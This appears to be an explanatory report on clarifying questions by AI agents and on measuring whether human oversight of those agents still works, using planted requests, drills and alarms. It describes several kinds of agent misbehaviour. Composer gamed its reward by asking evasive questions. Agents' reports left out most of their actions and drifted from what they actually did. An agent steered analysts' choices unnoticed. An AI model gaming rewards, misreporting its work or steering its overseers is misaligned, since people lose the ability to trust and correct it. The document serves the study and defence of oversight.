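In the tests with shortened requests, another model checked the questions for faults. The most common fault across the models was combining several questions into one. Among the GPT-5.2 runs that included any questions, 97% had badly formed ones. GPT-5.2 also asked more than it needed to in 38% of those runs and misread the reply in 30%. Gemini 3 Flash more often asked too little (31% of its runs) than too much (8%).

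The newest test of coding agents, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tells the agent to clarify the request, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether to ask. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client unlimited questions. It must then build the software with no further contact. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested, delivering working software in 67% of the tasks.

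Two of the models also tried the tasks without asking anything, and with the complete requirements from the start.

| Model | No contact with the client | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking closed 62% of the gap for Luna and 52% for GLM. Part of the remaining gap came from misunderstanding. When a second copy of each agent had to explain what the client wanted, it contradicted or couldn't explain 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed. The agents explained another 6% to 8% of all requirements correctly but then built them wrongly. These rates are low, but a task had about five requirements and counted as a success only if all of them worked.

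In this test, every request is incomplete and questions carry no penalty, so an agent loses nothing by asking too much. The test for *CONTRA* (2026), a method for choosing questions in code generation, is stricter. It includes 80 complete tasks alongside 419 incomplete ones, and any question about a complete task lowers the agent's precision score.

The Upwork conversations also give some support for asking early. On average, 69% of the requirements that clients left out of their first request but mentioned later came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came up after that, when an agent that had asked all its questions at the start might already be building.

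### When the user doesn't know either

Unlike the simulated Upwork client, which can answer any question about the requirements, a real operator may not know them all. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analyzed 100 real sessions and found that 56% of users' first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Agents could have used the project itself to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

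They give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. But the shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation got lost, so a second attempt would usually charge the customer twice. The owner doesn't know this, so the agent has to find it in the records rather than by asking her.

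Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind. With complete instructions, the eight strongest models fully completed 61% to 83% of them on the first try. When the models had only the user's partial understanding to work from, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, fell from 64% to 11%. Planning first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models that tried it. Those models often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

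The models could submit their work up to four times, and after each failure the simulated user described a problem she had seen, such as a customer paying twice. The models fixed 45% of the reported faults in their next attempt, but 40% remained unfixed after two. When the instructions stated the underlying rules, the models met 84% of the requirements behind those unfixed faults. They had often fixed only the case the user mentioned and missed the general rule. So if the head of IT finds the 2019 invoices gone, telling the agent to "keep everything the auditors might ask for" is safer than telling it to "put that folder back".

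Likewise, a storage agent that came across the audit in the finance department's mail would have had a good question to ask the head of IT.

### Training agents to ask for what people can tell them

Training can improve both what agents ask and how they decide whether to ask. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a small model that reads an incomplete software bug report and writes questions for the person who reported the bug. A separate coding agent receives the answers and tries to fix the bug.

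They first measured which information mattered by hiding details in 700 bug reports, which cut the coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and other signs of what had gone wrong seemed to matter most, although the ranking was statistically uncertain. They also studied which questions users could answer. A user can paste in an error message or look up which version of Python she has, but she probably can't describe the order in which the program's internal components run.

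During training, each set of questions earns up to four scores between 0 and 1:

1. The share of questions that the incomplete report doesn't already answer.
2. The share that are specific to this bug and don't repeat one another.
3. The share that the complete report can answer.
4. The average importance of the information they ask for.

The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set that scores too low at one stage gets nothing for that stage or any later one. The order matters because a question that the incomplete report already answers would otherwise get full marks at the third stage.

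The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 bugs against two of OpenAI's 2025 models.

| Who wrote the questions | Questions per bug | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI beat GPT-5 by three bugs out of 250, which could easily be chance. Its real advantage was needing 41% fewer questions. Still, the complete report answered only 37% of CLARITI's questions, so a user who knew no more than the report contained could not have answered most of them.

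When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the third score, success dropped to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions hurt performance by cluttering the coding agent's context. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano's questions were unanswerable just as often and still raised success by seven points.

### Scoring a question by its reply

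A trainer can also judge a question by what the reply adds. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) does this with CIGAsk, a method for training models that answer queries about tables and text. In one example, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user only rephrased the query, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

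CIGAsk gives each question a score of

log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply).

If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the question scores log 4, or about 1.4. A question scores about zero if the reply repeats the query, because the probability stays about the same. Deng's clarifier learned from a similar reward. CIGAsk takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model. When Li, Wu and Meng instead used the model in training to score its own questions, the quality of its answers fell from 0.795 to 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1.

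This score can't teach a model when to ask, because a run without a question gets no score at all. CIGAsk therefore adds a second reward:

| | The query is ambiguous | The query is clear |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The model doesn't ask | −0.3 | 0 |

Without the second reward, the trained model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous queries. With both rewards, it asked about 87% of them and about 26% of the clear ones. Because only about 16% of the queries in this benchmark are ambiguous, roughly three out of five of its questions would concern clear queries. The same training worked better on Google's Gemma 2, which asked about 81% of ambiguous queries and 3% of clear ones, so about five out of six of its questions would concern ambiguous ones.

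The method requires the right answer to each training query and a label for whether the query is ambiguous. Benchmarks include this information, but the head of IT's requests don't.

### Composer's evasive questions

Cursor's Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Its reward depended partly on the edits it made and did not count questions. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking. Without a change, the model would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

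Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 45% chance of being good has an expected reward of −0.1, so the model earns more by asking, even if the user has nothing to add. If the reply doesn't make the edit more likely to be good, the model earns more by asking again.

A 0.2 penalty for each question would make the model go ahead with any edit that has more than a 40% chance of being good. But the penalty would discourage useful questions as much as evasive ones. CIGAsk's first score can tell them apart, because the reply to an evasive question doesn't make the right answer more likely. Cursor couldn't simply copy that score, because nobody has written down the right answer to a user's real work.

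Composer's case is also a reason to be cautious about field data. An agent that asks more often on hard tasks may be recognising its own uncertainty, or it may have learned that asking is safer than attempting the task. Anthropic's figures don't show that Claude has learned this, but counting how often it stops can't rule it out.

### Users who always answer

Except in the studies of Claude Code and Composer, the agents in these experiments asked simulated users their questions. The simulated user usually has the complete request, replies immediately and never tires of questions. In the Upwork tests, a second model checks each of the client's replies for accuracy before the agent sees it.

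Real people are harder for agents to work with than simulated users, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on a benchmark where agents help users with tasks. The simulators inflated the agents' success rates and gave uniformly positive feedback, whereas people said when they were dissatisfied.

Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using the retail tasks from the same benchmark. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. An agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers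 of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an agent tuned on simulated users may serve some operators worse than others.

Training can also suffer when the user's replies are poor. When Li, Wu and Meng had a very small model play the user, only one of the eight replies they checked matched what the user was supposed to want. The model they trained with it asked clarifying questions on 46% of ambiguous queries instead of 87%, because such replies gave it less reason to ask. An operator who answers carelessly could have the same effect on an agent that learns from her.

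These simulated users don't change their minds either. When a real Upwork client had changed a requirement, the researchers gave the simulated client only the final version, and they left the study of changing requirements to future work. The shop owner and the other users in Liu's tasks learn more as they go, but the task's requirements stay fixed.

Training on such users could discourage the most useful question in the storage example. If nothing ever changes during training, the answer to "Has anything changed since Monday?" is always no. CIGAsk would give the agent no reward for getting that answer, and if Monday's request was clear, it would also deduct 0.3 for asking. To learn when the question is worth asking, an agent would need to train with some users who change their minds partway through a job.

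## How can an operator tell whether the feedback loop still works?

Suppose the storage agent sends the head of IT 60 requests in a day, and one of them would delete something she wants to keep. She approves 59 if she reads them all carefully, and all 60 if she approves them without reading. Her approval rate is at least 98% either way, so it is almost no help in judging whether her feedback is useful.

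She should also check that the agent's requests for approval still reach her. According to Anthropic, about 48% of active users of Claude Code in a terminal in June 2026 had at some point created a rule that let it run essentially any command without asking. Someone who has forgotten such a rule may think the lack of prompts means the agent is behaving well.

Asking the person who reviews an agent's work how carefully she reads it wouldn't settle whether the feedback loop still works. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. People fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

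Eye tracking did not reliably distinguish the defects people fixed from the ones they missed, and heart-rate data did not distinguish them at all. Time was more informative. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went on the repair.

### Five measures

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, recommends judging oversight by what people detect, how well and how quickly they intervene, their workload, and how well the work recovers. An approval prompt alone is not enough. The five measures below apply these criteria to an operator whose wishes can change.

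| Measure | How to collect it | What would distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted bad actions caught | Software outside the agent occasionally shows her a request she ought to refuse, and records her answer | Ignoring how many good requests she refuses |
| Time to a useful answer (median and slowest 5%) | Start the clock when the agent asks, and stop it when the agent has an answer it can act on | Leaving out questions she never answered |
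| Age of intent at each irreversible action | For each permanent deletion, log the time since she wrote or confirmed the instruction behind it | Resetting the clock whenever she sends any message |
| Share of needed questions asked, and of asked questions needed | In a sample of finished work, mark each point where her answer could have changed the agent's action enough to justify asking | Looking only at the questions the agent asked |
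| Time from a stop order to an actual stop | Start when she sends the order, and end at the last change to any file | Trusting the agent's message that it has stopped |

A median response time can hide the slowest answers. If an operator answers 90 of 100 questions within ten minutes and four the next day, but never answers the other six, the median is under ten minutes even though the slowest 5% have no answer.

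To check the age of intent, she should look at the oldest entries in the log, because one outdated instruction is enough to lose a folder. If the agent deletes the 2019 invoices on Wednesday morning because of an instruction from Monday morning, that instruction is 16 working hours old. At the rate given earlier, one change of mind every 40 working hours, there is a 33% chance she has changed her mind since.

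Questions an agent should have asked but didn't are hard to find, but an operator can estimate their number from a sample. Suppose the agent asked 20 questions in a month, 15 of them necessary, and made 500 other decisions without asking. The operator checks 100 of those decisions and finds two that needed a question, which suggests about ten among all 500. The agent therefore asked 15 of about 25 necessary questions, or 60%. But with only two such cases in the sample, the true share could be from about 30% to 85%.

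The stopping time is easier to interpret as a number of files. An agent that deletes five files a second and takes 20 seconds to stop will delete another 100.

### False threats in airport scanners

Airports have measured screeners' attention with planted cases for at least twenty years. In threat image projection, software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the scan again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

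The method aims to keep screeners alert, by making threats less rare, and to measure how many they catch. There is fairly good evidence that its scores reflect how well screeners detect real items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, and their odds of passing were nearly 50% higher for each additional standard deviation in their planted-image score.

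However, screeners caught more of the planted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener will catch 90% of real threats. In earlier research, screeners considered about a third of planted images unrealistic, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the method.

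It is less clear that planted images keep people alert. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at the job or had learned to recognise the images. As scores approached 90%, the test also distinguished less well between good screeners and very good ones. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images when this happens.

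A planted request for the storage agent should therefore look like one of the agent's own. "Delete the entire company drive" is too easy to recognize as wrong. The head of IT's deputy could instead plant a request to delete a folder that the head of IT exempted last week, which tests whether she applies her current wishes. If she approves it, the deputy should ask whether she still wants to keep the folder, because she may have changed her mind. Approving the planted request should have no effect, as in Anthropic's test of approval prompts. Her answer should stay out of the agent's training data, since the agent never proposed the action.

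### How many planted cases are enough?

Suppose she catches 15 of 20 planted requests. Her catch rate in the test is 75%, but her long-run rate could be quite different. Statisticians express this with a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. For a share p of n cases, one standard formula is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

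| Planted requests | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 53% to 89% |
| 100 | 75 | 66% to 82% |
| 400 | 300 | 71% to 79% |

If she caught 15 of 20 planted requests in March, her true catch rate may be anywhere from barely half to nearly nine in ten. A drop to 10 of 20 in April could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 75% to 50%, the deputy would need about 58 planted requests each month.

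Buser and colleagues found that airports needed about 100 planted images per screener before scores were consistent enough for a first impression. If a low score has consequences for the screener, they recommend a stricter standard, which took 159 to 324 images to meet, depending on the period. If 2.9% of requests were planted, as at the airport, a person who sees 60 requests a day would need nearly three months to see 100 planted ones.

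A small test can still reveal a large drop in the catch rate. Suppose the deputy raises the alarm whenever she misses three planted requests in a row. If she normally catches 75%, there will be a false alarm about once every 84 planted requests on average. If her rate falls to the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers managed, the alarm will come after about four on average.

### The agent's report and the record of its actions

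A low catch rate may be caused by the prompt. Reviewers often rely on the agent's account, which leaves out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is useful, since reviewers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. But reports were no more complete in sessions where the user later had to correct the agent, so a reader could not use the amount of detail as a warning.

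The reports also drifted towards the agent's original plan as its actions departed from that plan. So if the storage agent planned to archive a folder but deleted it instead, its report may be least reliable when the operator most needs it. The study doesn't show how often the reports were false. The researchers had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, but the model accepted far more claims than a person did, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

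Of the 355,942 actions in the logs, only 1,148 matched a pattern for irreversible commands, or about one for every five sessions. A list of these, taken straight from the log, would be short enough for an operator to read. For the storage agent's deletions, each entry could show the folder, the number of files, the instruction the agent relied on and how old that instruction is.

Independent evidence helps reviewers, but only to a limited extent. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who saw the exact details of an action, such as the file and the recipient, approved 43.3% of forbidden requests, compared with 55% for the plain prompt. Fuller displays, which drew on a history that software recorded without relying on the agent's account, did better still. But when a violation depended on several steps, even the best display did no better than a plain log, and reviewers approved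 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each. In a separate test, the monitoring software missed 7 of 120 violations and lacked the evidence to judge another 6.

Better displays can also give people false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes user studies in which a redesigned record of an agent's steps made people more confident, especially when they were wrong, possibly because it put green ticks beside some requirements the agent had not met as well as those it had. Before adopting a new display, an operator should check that it helps people catch a larger share of planted requests.

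### When the operator's view comes from the agent

A reviewer could catch every planted error and still contribute little of her own judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a realistic statistical problem. They estimated what an advisory programme had achieved for farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme. Along the way they made four choices between defensible options, such as how to measure productivity.

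According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant the agent had no influence. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

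Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake here, and people may defend their own views harder when the farms are real. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. But the result is a problem for any agent that learns what its operator wants from her choices. If she would have accepted whichever option it recommended, the agent learns nothing new from her choice.

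An operator can't detect this with planted errors, but could borrow Anthropic's method. When the storage agent has two acceptable options, such as compressing old files or moving them to cheaper disks, software could randomly choose which one the agent recommends. If the head of IT takes the recommended option in 34 of 40 such cases, most of her choices reflect the recommendation. The agent should then ask what she prefers before it shows her its recommendation.

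### Drills and alarms

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct testing. One way to test a failure mode is to cause it in a drill. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that cut off an operator's feedback to a software agent, so the drills suggested here are based on failures that have happened elsewhere.

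| What the deputy does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Holds back the operator's answers for four hours | The agent works on other folders and permanently deletes nothing it has asked about |
| Blocks messages in both directions for a day | The agent switches to the fallback she chose |
| Blocks only the agent's reports | She notices that they have stopped |
| Adds an exception, then triggers compaction | The agent still obeys the exception |
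| Asks her to stop the agent from her phone in the middle of a batch | The last change comes within the time she has set |

The deputy should run these tests on a copy of the drive and write down the expected result beforehand. A few successes are weak evidence. If one stop order in four failed, ten in a row would still succeed about 6% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing the agent's honesty too, for instance by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it admits it can't.

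Between drills, the operator needs alarms, like the one Waymo set up for sudden jumps in requests from its cars. Suppose her agents send her an average of six questions an hour, independently of one another. Fifteen or more in an hour would happen by chance about once in 700 working hours, so an alarm at that level would seldom go off without a reason. She also needs an alarm for an hour with no questions, which would happen by chance about once in 400 hours. It could mean that the agents have stopped asking or that their messages no longer reach her. Real questions tend to come in clusters, so both alarms would go off somewhat more often than this.

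Her own behaviour can also be a warning sign. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Either change could also mean she has become more skilled, so the deputy should follow up with planted requests before drawing conclusions.

### Workload and trust

Planted requests would add little to a busy person's reading. At the airport's rate, someone who handles 60 requests a day would see fewer than two planted ones. These would take her about a minute a day if she spent 33 seconds on each, as Hossain's reviewers typically did on the most informative prompt. The drills and the review of finished work would take much longer, so she might do those only once a month.

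The more serious threat is to trust, because a reviewer who knows about the tests may treat every odd request as another test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports no planted image in it. This is one reason they want airports to keep running covert tests with real items. The head of IT could likewise catch a planted request, relax, and approve the next odd request.

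People may also be more attentive only briefly after catching an error. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task without errors came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an employer could use such data in performance reviews, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people work towards it. A reviewer whose pay depends on her catch rate has a reason to refuse anything unusual, including requests she would otherwise approve.

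The employer can reduce these problems by telling reviewers in advance that planted requests exist, revealing each one right after the reviewer answers, and keeping individual scores out of pay and promotion decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or get further training. If several people miss the same planted request, the employer should first check what the prompt showed them.
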